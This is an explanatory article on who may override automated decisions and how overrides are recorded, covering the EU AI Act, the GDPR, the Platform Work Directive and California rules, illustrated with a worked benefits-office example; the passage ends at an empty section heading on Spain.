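# Human override of automated decisions: who may countermand a machine and how the act is recorded

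## What it means to override an automated decision

An override is a human decision that replaces the output of an automated system in a particular case. Public bodies, banks, hospitals and employers use software to decide who receives a benefit, a loan, a treatment or a job interview, and they commonly name someone who can overrule it. That person's actual power varies widely. Some can change a result with a click, some can only send a note to a manager, and some can change a result but learn of the decision only after the payment has gone through.

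A benefits office might receive 10,000 claims a month. Its software reads each application, compares it with payroll and tax records, and grants or refuses the claim. The result waits in a queue for two working days before the office sends the letter and starts payment on granted claims. Ten caseworkers can open any claim in the queue and change the result. One claim comes from a hotel cleaner whose job ended in March. Her former employer was slow to report it, so the payroll record still shows a wage, and the software refuses her claim.

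The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, discusses a very similar case in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In that case, a welfare system has reason to alert a person and, if necessary, hand over the decision when income records conflict with the income a claimant declared. The EDPS also warns against assuming that such handovers will happen. Software with no mechanism for deferring to a person raises no alert and processes the cleaner's refusal like any other.

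### The system and its overseer

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a case, or recommends one that takes effect unless someone changes it. The EDPS includes systems that run on fixed rules as well as those that use AI, so a benefits calculator from the 1990s would qualify. Software that only suggests a decision, and leaves a caseworker to write it herself, is a decision-support tool. In practice the difference can be small, because a caseworker can copy out suggestions all day without thinking about them. The EDPS therefore advises organisations to treat a recommendation system as if it were deciding alone wherever staff rely on it heavily.

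EU law calls an organisation the "provider" of an AI system if it develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The "deployer" is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft standard on logging, uses the same definitions. Here the provider is a software company and the deployer is the benefits office.

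The overseer is the person whose job is to supervise the system's decisions. The caseworkers are therefore overseers, while the front-desk clerk who types in the applications is a user. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) draws this distinction and adds that oversight can be split between one person who watches the system's technical behaviour in aggregate and professionals who judge individual outputs. The office might have an analyst who notices that refusals rose by a fifth in April but doesn't review individual claims.

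According to *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), an overseer can step in without taking part in every decision, and the normal decision process does not depend on them. Most claims at the office therefore go out without any human judgement. The caseworkers are overseers because they can change the outcome, and a person who sits beside the system without that ability does not count as one. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) interprets the EU's AI Act as requiring that someone be able to override the system, not merely be present.

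### Disregard, override, reverse, stop

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to decide not to use it, to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and to halt it with a stop button or something similar. The article does not define the three quoted verbs.

European standards bodies are now turning them into engineering requirements in a draft called prEN 18229-3. DIN, the German standards institute, published its edition, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August 2026, with public comment open until 7 October. It has a clause on the "intervention functions" of a "designated person", with separate headings for disregard, override, reverse and "safe state transition", though the headings may still change. The draft is mainly for organisations that put AI systems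 on the market or into service, according to the scope statement in BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the British listing of the same document. The benefits office's supplier would therefore be the first to have to meet the requirements, and caseworkers would use the resulting buttons and screens.

In the plain sense of the words, the four acts do different things to the cleaner's claim.

To disregard an output is to leave it unused without replacing it. A caseworker who distrusts the refusal sets it aside, and the claim returns to the undecided cases. The cleaner is no longer wrongly refused, but she still has no money while she waits for someone to decide her claim.

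To override an automated decision is to replace the system's output with a human decision. Within the two days, the caseworker phones the hotel, confirms that the job ended, and changes "refuse" to "grant". The cleaner then receives a letter granting the application.

Reversing a machine decision means undoing it after it has taken effect. If the caseworker discovers three weeks later that the software wrongly denied a claim, she can order back payment, but she cannot undo the claimant's late rent. Reversing a wrongly granted claim is harsher, because it means recovering money that the claimant has probably spent.

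To stop is to halt the whole system. ISO/IEC's technical specification *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) defines a safe state as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control, and classes uncertain states as unsafe. The benefits software is easy to switch off, but leaving the office in a safe state takes planning, because some 2,300 new claims arrive each week and existing claimants depend on their payments. A decent design would keep current payments running and send undecided claims to the caseworkers. A stop that also froze the payment file would harm more people than the fault it was meant to contain.

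The provider, as well as the office, can take the software out of use. *The Law of Stop* (2026) discusses the overseer's power to stop a system alongside the provider's duty to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a high-risk system that does not conform to the Act. A caseworker's stop halts one office's system based on what she has seen that morning, while a withdrawal by the provider could affect every office that bought the product.

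How an overseer learns of a case limits what she can do about it. The DIN draft sorts oversight measures into continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and retrospective review. A caseworker alerted on the day of a refusal can override it, but a colleague who samples last month's decisions for quality can only reverse them.

### Prior approval, appeals and changes to the rules

Researchers on oversight often use "intervention" for much more than these four acts. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which grew out of a research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, uses the word for anything from correcting one output to escalating a decision, retraining the system or redesigning it. Such a broad meaning suits a theory of oversight, but it obscures differences that matter when an office decides who may do what.

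People most often confuse override with prior approval, under which nothing happens until a human agrees. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) separates systems whose outputs people can override from systems in which certain actions cannot execute without human judgement. They differ in practice when the caseworker does nothing. With an override power, the cleaner's refusal still goes out on the third day, but with prior approval it stays in the queue.

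Prior approval is usually safer for a single grave decision, but less clearly so across 10,000 claims. Ten caseworkers who had to approve everything would each handle about 1,000 claims a month, which leaves roughly ten minutes per claim if they did nothing else. Under that load, they can end up signing without reviewing. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* makes the corresponding argument about law, that a person who merely rubber-stamps outputs provides no meaningful oversight, so an overseer who can intervene may protect people better than a compulsory approver who does not look. Offices can also combine prior approval with override. Seck's proposed design assigns each case to one of four tiers, two of which let the decision complete and two of which suspend it. The benefits office could let grants through subject to override and hold every refusal for approval.

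An appeal begins with the person affected. The cleaner disputes her refusal, and a reviewer looks at the claim again. If she wins, the refusal is reversed, as it could be by an overseer, but the two processes expose different mistakes. Appeals reach only the decisions that claimants know about, understand and have the energy to fight, and hardly anyone appeals against a benefit they should not have received. Caseworkers can find both wrongful refusals and wrongful awards, including errors that no claimant will report.

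Changing the system's rules or thresholds affects every later case but does not by itself change earlier ones. Suppose the cleaner's problem is widespread because the payroll feed runs a month behind for seasonal workers, and 200 claims a month fail as a result. Caseworkers could override 200 refusals every month, or the office could set the software to ignore payroll entries more than thirty days old for those claimants. The new rule would stop the refusals, but the office would still have to find and reverse the old ones. A rule change decides thousands of claims that nobody has read yet, so an office has good reason not to let a caseworker with one file open make it. The people who hold the two powers should still inform each other, or caseworkers will keep correcting the same error by hand. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), which turns the AI Act into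 a questionnaire for hiring software, includes a question on whether human judgements that differ from the system's outputs are used to update it.

### Five parts of an override power

A policy rule such as "staff may override the system" leaves most of the power undefined. A workable rule needs to define who may override a decision, on what grounds and within what time, what effect the override has, and how it is recorded.

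The holder of the power to override is the person who may use it. ISO/IEC defines a controller as an "authorized human or another external agent", but the specification leaves open who should be in charge. When nobody holds the power, people can see an error and object to it but cannot change anything. Ofqual, the exams regulator, came close to this in 2020, when it used an algorithm to standardise school grades and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, the external advisory group that Ofqual had set up had no power to alter how the algorithm was applied.

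Grounds are the reasons that justify using the power. One question in the recruitment questionnaire is whether overseers may act only in exceptional cases defined in advance or may also correct ordinary mistakes, such as a misread CV. If the benefits office allows overrides only for "proven data error", the cleaner's caseworker has to prove that the payroll record is wrong before she can act. If the office gives no grounds, two caseworkers will treat identical claims differently, or both will leave the machine's answer alone because neither knows what is permitted. Polish employment offices had a similar problem between 2014 and 2019. An algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received, and advisers had formal authority to change the category. According to the EDPS, advisers lacked clear guidelines on when and how to do so, and some local managers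 discouraged or forbade it. Heavy workloads and thin training made matters worse, so missing grounds were not the only cause.

The time window is the period in which an override still works, which is two working days in the example. Without a window, every correction is a reversal, because the letter has already gone out and the caseworker has to repair the damage. If the window never closed, a claimant could never be sure that her grant was final. The DIN draft has one clause on the "reaction timeframe" and another on situations in which real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, which implies that some systems act too fast for a person to override them in time.

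An override's effect is what it actually changes. The caseworker may click "grant" and see the screen turn green, but the cleaner gets nothing if the payment program copied the results the night before. If the software recalculates all open claims at midnight, it may restore the refusal. Or the click may only send a recommendation to a team leader, in which case the team leader holds the power to override and the office has misdescribed the caseworker's job. An override can also be one-way, allowing caseworkers to turn refusals into grants but not grants into refusals.

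The record states the machine's output, what it was changed to, who changed it, when and why. If the cleaner's grant has no such record, an auditor who finds it six months later sees a payment that contradicts the payroll data and cannot tell whether the caseworker checked the facts carefully by phone or did a friend a favour. The caseworker cannot defend herself, and the office cannot count its overrides or learn that the payroll feed keeps causing them.

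A person can have full power to override a decision and still not use it. The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from work by Sterz and colleagues: a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, the agency to overrule the system, and intentions that fit the role. The five parts most easily leave out access to information. A caseworker may have every permission she needs, but her screen may show only "refused: income", without indicating that the income figure dates from March.

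### Automation bias and the two errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for contrary evidence. The AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, similarly describes a possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on what a system produces. Agreeing with the machine is not in itself a sign of this bias. A caseworker who checks the payroll date, finds it current and lets the refusal stand has done her job. A colleague who lets the same refusal stand because the software is usually right hasn't checked, and he would have been wrong on the cleaner's claim. No one can tell from the outcome of a single claim whether the caseworker checked. How often people skip the check, and under what conditions, is an empirical question for later.

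An overseer can go wrong in two ways. She can leave a wrong output in place, as the colleague does in the cleaner's case, or she can make a mistaken override, which replaces a right output with a wrong one. She might, for example, believe a claimant who says a job ended when it did not. A correct override replaces a wrong output with a right decision. When the output is an amount of money, a caseworker can also replace one wrong figure with another. *Keeping an Eye on AI* likewise treats human intervention as a source of risk, in addition to the system itself.

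If a system making yes-or-no decisions makes *E* errors, and overseers make *C* correct and *M* mistaken overrides, then *E* − *C* + *M* wrong decisions remain. Suppose the software gets 500 of 10,000 claims wrong and caseworkers change 300 results, an override rate of 3 per cent. At that rate, the number of errors can fall, stay the same or rise. If 200 of the changes are correct and 100 mistaken, 400 errors remain. With 150 of each, the total stays at 500. With 100 correct and 200 mistaken, it rises to 600.

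The two errors also look different in the records. A mistaken override has the caseworker's name and a time attached, at least where the office keeps records. When she lets a wrong refusal stand, the file shows an ordinary machine decision, and the office has no reason to open it again unless the cleaner appeals.

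## What the law says about who must be able to override

Lawmakers have written more about the holder of an override power than about any of its other four parts. Statutes in the EU, the United Kingdom and California describe the person who must be able to change an automated decision, and several specify what that person has to know. They contain much less about the grounds for an override, and almost nothing about how long a decision should be delayed to allow one.

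Lawmakers use that description in two ways. Some require an organisation to have such a person. Others use it to define the law's scope, so that the rules on automated decisions don't apply if a competent person really decides. The benefits office needs to know which kind of law applies to it. Having a caseworker study every refusal might exempt the office from a whole set of duties under the second kind, but only fulfil an existing duty under the first.

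### The EU AI Act

The AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider of a high-risk system and its deployer. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. Under Article 14(4), in the European Commission's consolidated text, these people must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output and stop the system. They must also be able to understand its capacities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and stay alert to automation bias. Article 26(2), which Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* summarises for businesses, requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

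In the cleaner's case, the software company would be responsible for whether the screen offers a way to change "refuse" to "grant" and shows enough about the income figure for anyone to question it. The office would be responsible for whether the caseworker can recognise an outdated payroll entry and whether her manager lets her act on it. If the override button works but the manager has told staff never to use it, the software company has met its responsibility and the office has not.

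Both duties leave room for argument. The oversight measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. The provider may build them into the system, where technically feasible, or specify measures for the deployer to carry out, so the override need not be part of the system. For example, the supplier could instruct the office to hold results for two days and let staff correct them in the payment program. Article 14 also sets no number of overseers and no minimum time per case. An office with one trained caseworker for 10,000 claims would have someone with competence and authority, so a regulator who objected would have to argue that one person cannot oversee that many claims "effectively".

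The Act goes further for remote biometric identification systems, such as a camera network that compares faces with a watchlist, and requires prior approval. Article 14(5) forbids the deployer to act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The second check is less useful if it relies on the first. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms one false match in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will wrongly confirm about one false match in a hundred, but if the second simply trusts the first, the rate stays at one in ten. The real rate is probably somewhere in between, because a blurred image that fools one checker will often fool the other. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, and this exception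 covers many of the most likely users.

All these duties apply only to high-risk systems. According to Arthur Cox, an Irish law firm, putting a person at the end of the process does not take a system out of that class under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, because human involvement cannot change the system's purpose or the area in which the organisation means to use it. A high-risk system still needs human oversight to comply. The draft also treats linked systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person, so the benefits office could not avoid these duties by splitting its software into an income checker and a ranking tool. Arthur Cox cautions that the text could still change as a result of consultation.

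The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments from 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in the areas listed in Annex III of the Act, including employment, essential services, law enforcement and migration. For AI in products already covered by EU product legislation, the date is 2 August 2028. The Commission's text as of 27 July 2026 shows no amendment to Article 14.

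Once the duties apply, a breach of Article 14 could cost €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to *Art. 14 Human Oversight*, a compliance reference from myctrl.tools. That threat may persuade a supplier to build a proper override function, but it does little to help the cleaner. Article 14 does not void a refusal on the ground that no competent person could have changed it. She would have to base any claim of her own on data protection law, which is older and already in force.

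### The GDPR and its British version

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the result.

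An organisation cannot avoid Article 22 just by having an employee press "confirm", according to joint guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities finalised in 2018. The person who oversees the decision must have the authority and competence to change it and must consider all the relevant data. Otherwise the decision still counts as "solely" automated, and Article 22 applies in full.

Under this test, the benefits office could comply with Article 14 of the AI Act and still breach Article 22 of the GDPR. Its caseworkers can open any claim in the queue, which is roughly what the AI Act will require, but they open few. On the ordinary reading of Article 22, the decisions on the thousands of claims that nobody opens are solely automated, even if well-qualified people could have stopped them. The office therefore needs a law that authorises it to decide those claims that way.

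Often one organisation produces a score and another acts on it. In case C-634/21, a bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that the decision was the bank's. On 7 December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. On SCHUFA's view, the agency would have owed the applicant nothing under Article 22, and the bank could not have explained a score it had not calculated.

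A loan officer's authority on paper is therefore not a complete defence. If she follows the score in nearly every case, the agency may count as the decision-maker, even though its staff have never spoken to the applicant. The court did not say how heavily she must rely on the score, which leaves reliance hard to prove, since frequent agreement does not show whether she checked the files.

Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts after its systems signalled fraud, and it told the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that employees had reviewed the cases. In April 2023 the court found that the employees' part was little more than symbolic and treated the deactivations as automated decisions. An employer that relies on human review should therefore expect a court to examine what the reviewers contributed. Infringing Article 22 can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover,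 whichever is higher.

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The general restriction now covers only significant decisions that draw on sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin. An organisation may leave other significant decisions to software provided it informs the people affected and lets them make representations, contest the result and obtain human intervention.

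In a British benefits office, the cleaner might therefore deal with a person only after she was refused, and only if she asked to. Under the Act, a person may thus reverse the decision afterwards instead of overriding it before it takes effect. Ministers can also specify by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement, so the standard can change without a new Act of Parliament.

### The Platform Work Directive

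The EU's most specific rules on overriding cover couriers, drivers and others who find work through an app. The Platform Work Directive, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), applies to systems that "take or support" significant decisions about a person's assignments, pay or account. This wording avoids the dispute about "solely", because a platform cannot escape the rules by showing that a manager makes the final decision with the software's help. The rules on human oversight also protect people who are genuinely self-employed, but the directive's right to human review does not extend to those who count as business users under an earlier EU regulation on online platforms.

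Article 10(2) requires a platform to employ enough people to oversee and evaluate the effects of individual decisions. They must have the competence, training and authority for the job, "including for overriding automated decisions". Unlike Article 14 of the AI Act, this makes the number of overseers a legal matter. A platform with one overseer for a million deliveries a day could fail the requirement, however well trained that person was. The article also protects overseers from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing their work, so a manager could not lawfully cut an overseer's bonus for reinstating too many couriers.

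Overseers under Article 10(2) need not review every decision. For the most serious ones, Article 10(5) requires more than a power to override. A human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's contract or account, and any other decision that does equivalent harm. But that sentence does not require the person to have any competence, training or authority. A clerk who clicked "confirm" forty times an hour might satisfy its literal wording, though the Amsterdam court dismissed that kind of contribution as symbolic. A court could well hold that someone who merely confirms has not taken a decision, but the directive does not settle the question.

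Under Article 11, the worker can also obtain an explanation of any decision that the system took or supported, and the platform must name a contact person with whom she can discuss it. This person must also have the necessary competence, training and authority, but for discussing and clarifying the facts and reasons, and may have no power to unblock her account. If the platform restricts her account, refuses to pay her for work or takes a decision of similar weight, it must give her written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect.

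She or her representative can then request a review, and the platform must send a substantiated written reply within two weeks of receiving the request. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it without delay and within two weeks of adopting the decision, or compensate her if correction is impossible. Read literally, the directive can require the correction before the reply is due. If a platform suspends a courier on 1 March and she requests a review on 10 March, the reply is due by 24 March, but the correction was due by 15 March.

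Other provisions address the system as well as single decisions. At least every two years, a platform must evaluate the effects of its automated decisions with the involvement of workers' representatives. If its oversight reveals a high risk of discrimination, or decisions that infringed someone's rights, the platform must prevent such decisions in future, by modifying or abandoning the system if appropriate. A platform whose overseers kept correcting the same error by hand, as the benefits caseworkers might, would therefore have a legal duty to address the recurring error.

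Data protection authorities enforce the data protection aspects of these articles, with fines capped at the same limit as for Article 22 of the GDPR. Member states add their own penalties. The directive also requires member states to let their courts order a platform to disclose relevant evidence, including confidential material. That power could matter a good deal in a dispute like the one with Uber, where the worker cannot see what happened between the software's alert and the closing of her account.

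### Which countries adopted the directive in time

A directive binds governments, and a courier generally cannot invoke one in court against a private company until her country has adopted it. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), a Hungarian report that draws on a survey by the news site EUobserver. About ten more countries had completed consultations or published plans, while Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, a separate issue from who can override an algorithm.

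Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) counted only three countries in late November, and Lithuania was not among them, which suggests that Lithuania finished in the last days. Eight governments, including Germany's, had not published a draft, and France's labour minister had acknowledged that France would be late. Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) cites a Commission spokesperson who likewise said that most states had not yet notified the Commission of their measures. Silvia Rainone, a researcher at the European Trade Union Institute, told EUobserver that the delay was not especially dramatic, particularly in countries with recent or coming elections. She was more worried that some governments, such as Czechia's, might use the new laws to lower existing protection.

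The Commission can now take governments that are late in adopting the platform rules to the Court of Justice, which can impose a lump sum and daily penalties. Human Rights Watch notes that in 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million for its delay over another directive, on whistleblowers. It also suspects that some governments are waiting because they hope the EU will weaken the platform rules, which employers' groups have asked the Commission to rewrite in part. Until these countries legislate, couriers there can still use Article 22 of the GDPR, which is narrower because it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing.

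Countries that met the deadline may also have adopted a weaker version of the directive. In July, Estonia's ministry told dv.ee's *Платформы довольны* (2026) that its bill would require a person to take part in decisions to dismiss a worker, block an account or limit payments, and would let the worker demand a review if no one did. This is weaker than the directive, which requires a person to take the decision and grants a review whether or not a person was involved. However, the ministry's adviser was summarising the bill for a newspaper, and the enacted wording may follow the directive more closely. Bolt and Wolt, which the law will bind, welcomed the government's minimal approach.

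### California's privacy regulations

California defines a qualified human reviewer more precisely than any of the European texts, and uses the definition to determine which businesses have duties. Its regulations took effect on 1 January 2026 (California Office of Administrative Law, *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action*, 2025), and businesses must meet the requirements on automated decisions from 1 January 2027. Those requirements apply when a business uses technology to replace, or "substantially replace", human decision-making about a consumer's finances, housing, education, employment or healthcare.

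Technology substantially replaces a human when the business uses its output without human involvement, and human involvement has three conditions. As Taft's *Reminder* (2026), a notice from an American law firm, sets them out, the reviewer must:

- know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output, together with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision;
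- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The second condition, which has no counterpart in Article 14 of the AI Act, concerns what the reviewer does with each file. Training and authority cannot substitute for it. A loan officer who has the authority to overrule any score, and knows how to, still fails the test for every application she does not open. She also fails if she opens the application but reads only the score when other relevant information was available.

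If a business has no reviewer who meets all three conditions, it must notify people before it uses the technology, let them opt out, and explain on request how the system processed their information and reached its output. If it has such a reviewer, the software falls outside the definition and the business has none of these duties. Under the EU's draft guidelines, by contrast, the human's presence would not change the system's status.

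Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology* recounts that the California Privacy Protection Agency greatly simplified its rules' definition of automated decisionmaking technology in May 2025 after broad criticism, narrowing the range of activities covered. Some people then wanted the agency to restore an explicit reference to AI, and others still thought the definition too broad. The agency rejected both complaints in *FSOR Appendix B*, its published replies to comments. It considers AI already covered whenever the technology replaces a human in a significant decision, so the rules treat a simple formula and a language model the same way.

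According to the National Law Review's *Deadline Approaches for Complying With California Rules on Automated Decision-making Technology*, a business in California need not let people opt out of automated decisions if they can appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the result. The business must still give them notice and an explanation. Some tools for hiring, admissions, allocating work and setting pay are exempt from the opt-out requirement even without an appeal, if they work for their purpose and do not unlawfully discriminate.

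The appeal route will often take much less staff time. Suppose a hypothetical lender receives 10,000 applications a month. A ten-minute review of each would take about 1,670 hours. If the software rejects 3,000 applicants and one in twenty of them appeals, a half-hour review of every appeal would take 75 hours. With a gap that large, many businesses will probably prefer to automate the decision and hear appeals. The lender would comply with the law even though no person would look at most rejected applicants' cases.

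The state's attorney general and the agency enforce the rules. Fines for 2025 and 2026 run up to $2,633 per violation, or $7,988 if it was intentional. The agency adjusts these amounts every other January and will next do so in January 2027, when the new duties begin.

### California's law on discipline and dismissal

On 30 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed another workplace law, SB 947. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), from 1 July 2027 an employer may not rely "solely" on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. The employer may rely "primarily" on one if it directs a human to corroborate the decision. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* described the law more broadly, as banning employers from relying on AI to decide to fire someone.

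The reviewer can corroborate the output with the data that went into it or with other material, such as personnel files, an employee's work, a manager's evaluation or interviews with witnesses. The statute's "or" weakens the safeguard because a reviewer can comply by checking only the input data, which may itself be wrong. For example, a hotel's software might recommend dismissing a cleaner for absence because the attendance record omits three shifts that she worked at another branch. A reviewer who compares the recommendation with the attendance record will find that they agree. To find the mistake, the reviewer would have to check the other branch's rota or talk to the cleaner.

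If the reviewer concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, or if the employer cannot corroborate it, the law bars the employer from using it to discipline or dismiss a worker. No manager can lawfully override the reviewer's conclusion, but the employer may still dismiss the worker on other evidence. The statute requires the reviewer to be "a human" but does not require training, seniority or independence, so an employer could choose the supervisor who wanted the dismissal.

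Employers may also dispute whether they relied on the software enough to need a reviewer. The National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* says the statute does not define "primarily relies" and predicts litigation over the phrase. A company whose managers receive a productivity score alongside four other reports could plausibly claim it relied on all five. SCHUFA's opponents in Luxembourg had to show heavy reliance before Article 22 applied to the agency, and Californian employees could face a similar dispute over how much the score counted.

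The legislature helped the employee by shifting the burden of proof. Once she shows that the employer used an automated system to make a disciplinary decision or deactivate her, the employer has to prove either that it did not rely primarily on the output or that it followed the rules. Without that shift, she would need evidence about a manager's reasoning that only the company has.

SB 947 covers a narrower group than the bill Newsom vetoed in 2025. The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* explains that the earlier bill included independent contractors and extended to hiring, promotion and job assignments. SB 947 protects employees, so a driver classified as an independent contractor would have no claim under it to a human check on her deactivation, while a self-employed driver in a country that has adopted the EU directive would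 be entitled to have a person make the decision. A collective agreement can waive SB 947 if it does so explicitly and offers its own protection from algorithmic management.

An employer that relied primarily on the software must tell the employee so in a separate written notice when it informs her of the decision. The notice must also state that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, and must name a human contact for further questions. She can then request a description of her own data that the system used. Each violation carries a civil penalty of $500, so a company that dismissed 100 people without a proper review would owe $50,000 if each dismissal counted as one violation. The statute also allows civil actions in which a court can award punitive damages and lawyers' fees, which could cost a large employer far more than the penalty. To defend itself, the company would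 have to prove what the reviewer examined and concluded, and a manager's memory of looking at the file would be weak evidence without a written record.

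## How organisations divide the power and limit its use

A law may require a benefits office to employ someone who can change the software's decisions, but let the office decide whether that person can act alone, needs a manager's consent, or can change decisions only in the claimant's favour. When the office's rules make overriding easier, staff correct more of the software's wrong decisions but also replace more of its right decisions with wrong ones.

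### Acting alone or with a second person

Under front-line discretion, the caseworker who reads the file can change the result herself. She can phone the hotel in the morning and grant the cleaner's claim before lunch. This is fast, but the office loses some consistency because caseworkers may apply different standards. Nobody else reviews the override before the payment goes out, so a mistake or a favour to a friend can get through.

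Supervisor sign-off adds that check. In the earlier example, caseworkers made 200 correct and 100 mistaken overrides, and 400 errors remained. Suppose a team leader must approve each of those 300 overrides. She rejects 70 of the mistaken ones, but also 30 of the correct ones. Errors fall from 400 to 360, and at ten minutes a case her reviews take 50 hours a month.

The gain disappears if the extra step discourages caseworkers from proposing changes. With half as many proposals, in the same proportions, 430 errors would remain, more than with no sign-off. On these figures, sign-off stops reducing errors once caseworkers give up two in seven of the changes they would have made alone. Giving up mainly the doubtful changes would do less damage, but a busy caseworker may drop whichever take longest to write up.

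*Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary by the law firm DLA Piper, describes the same imbalance. A reviewer who disagrees with a system may have to justify herself more fully than one who agrees, and where volumes are high this can mean that a tool meant to support decisions in effect makes them. An office could reduce the imbalance by asking caseworkers to give reasons for a sample of the refusals they let stand, though that also takes time.

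Sometimes an organisation deliberately makes it harder to override a machine than to follow it. Suppose a hospital's software warns that a patient may have sepsis, and a nurse can start the tests on her own but needs a doctor's approval to dismiss the warning. The rule makes it less likely that a tired nurse will dismiss a real case. It also encourages unnecessary tests, because at night ordering them may be quicker than finding a doctor.

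Two-person agreement requires the consent of a colleague of equal rank instead of a superior. The AI Act requires two people to confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it, which guards against the machine's errors. If a benefits office requires two people to change an output, the rule instead protects the software's answer, even when it is wrong.

Whether requiring a second signature helps depends on how accurately caseworkers judge refusals. Suppose 100 of 1,000 refusals are wrong, and each caseworker recognises 80 per cent of the wrong ones. If each also mistakenly overturns 5 per cent of the right refusals, one caseworker acting alone leaves 65 errors, while two who judge independently and must agree to overturn a refusal leave about 38. If each mistakenly overturns only 1 per cent, one leaves 29 errors and two leave about 36. A second signature therefore helps most where overrides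 are often mistaken, and it can increase errors where they rarely are.

The office needs a separate rule for who may stop the whole system, because the evidence for a stop is a pattern across many claims and anyone in the office may notice it first. The office handles about 460 claims each working day and normally gets about 23 wrong. If the payroll feed failed and the error rate rose to 40 per cent, it would get about 184 wrong a day. A needless one-day stop would delay 460 claims by a day, but a wrongly refused claimant can lose weeks of income. The office could sensibly let any caseworker stop the software and require a manager to restart it. The danger is that repeated false alarms would each add another day's claims to the backlog.

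### Limits on grounds, direction, amount and duration

An office can also give a caseworker the power to act alone but restrict what she does with it.

A list of permitted grounds prevents overrides based on sympathy or a hunch. But it also encourages caseworkers to leave a wrong output alone when no ground fits, or to pick the nearest one, which makes the record misleading. Adding "other, with reasons" to the list solves most of this but restores much of the discretion that the list took away.

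A one-way override, which lets staff reverse the software's decisions in only one direction, keeps them from making the mistakes that the organisation fears most. If caseworkers can overturn only refusals, they cannot wrongly cut off a claimant whom the software has accepted, but they also cannot stop a payment that they know to be wrong.

Lending shows why an organisation might treat overrides that approve an applicant differently from overrides that refuse one. Suppose a lender's software approves applicants who score at least 600. A loan officer who approves someone at 585 puts the lender's money at risk, and the lender will find out if the borrower stops paying. An officer who refuses someone at 640 may be just as wrong, but nobody will learn whether the applicant would have repaid. The officer may also have refused because of an accent or an address, which the lender would never have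 allowed into the score. A lender that judged overrides only by later defaults would miss every mistaken refusal. Lenders therefore have good reason to count the two kinds of override separately and to have a second person review refusals that go against the score.

Caps on size limit the damage from one bad judgement. If a loan officer may approve loans of up to €10,000 for applicants who score below the cut-off, she cannot lose €200,000 on a single applicant. She can still split an €18,000 loan into two of €9,000, so the lender needs to apply the cap to the borrower's total debt. A cap also delays large, justified exceptions, because someone more senior has to approve them.

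Caps on the number of overrides are harder to defend. If each of the ten caseworkers could change only 30 results a month, the override rate could never exceed 3 per cent, however badly the software performed. A claimant whose file came up late in the month might lose her benefit because her caseworker had already used all 30 overrides.

An expiry date limits how long an override can stay in force after the facts behind it change. Suppose software refuses a cleaner's claim, and a caseworker overrides it because her hotel job ended in March. She may find other work in June, so if the override expires after three months, the software decides again on newer data. But if the payroll record still shows the hotel wage, the software will repeat its original error, and a caseworker will have to notice it again.

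### Spain's one-way override for domestic violence

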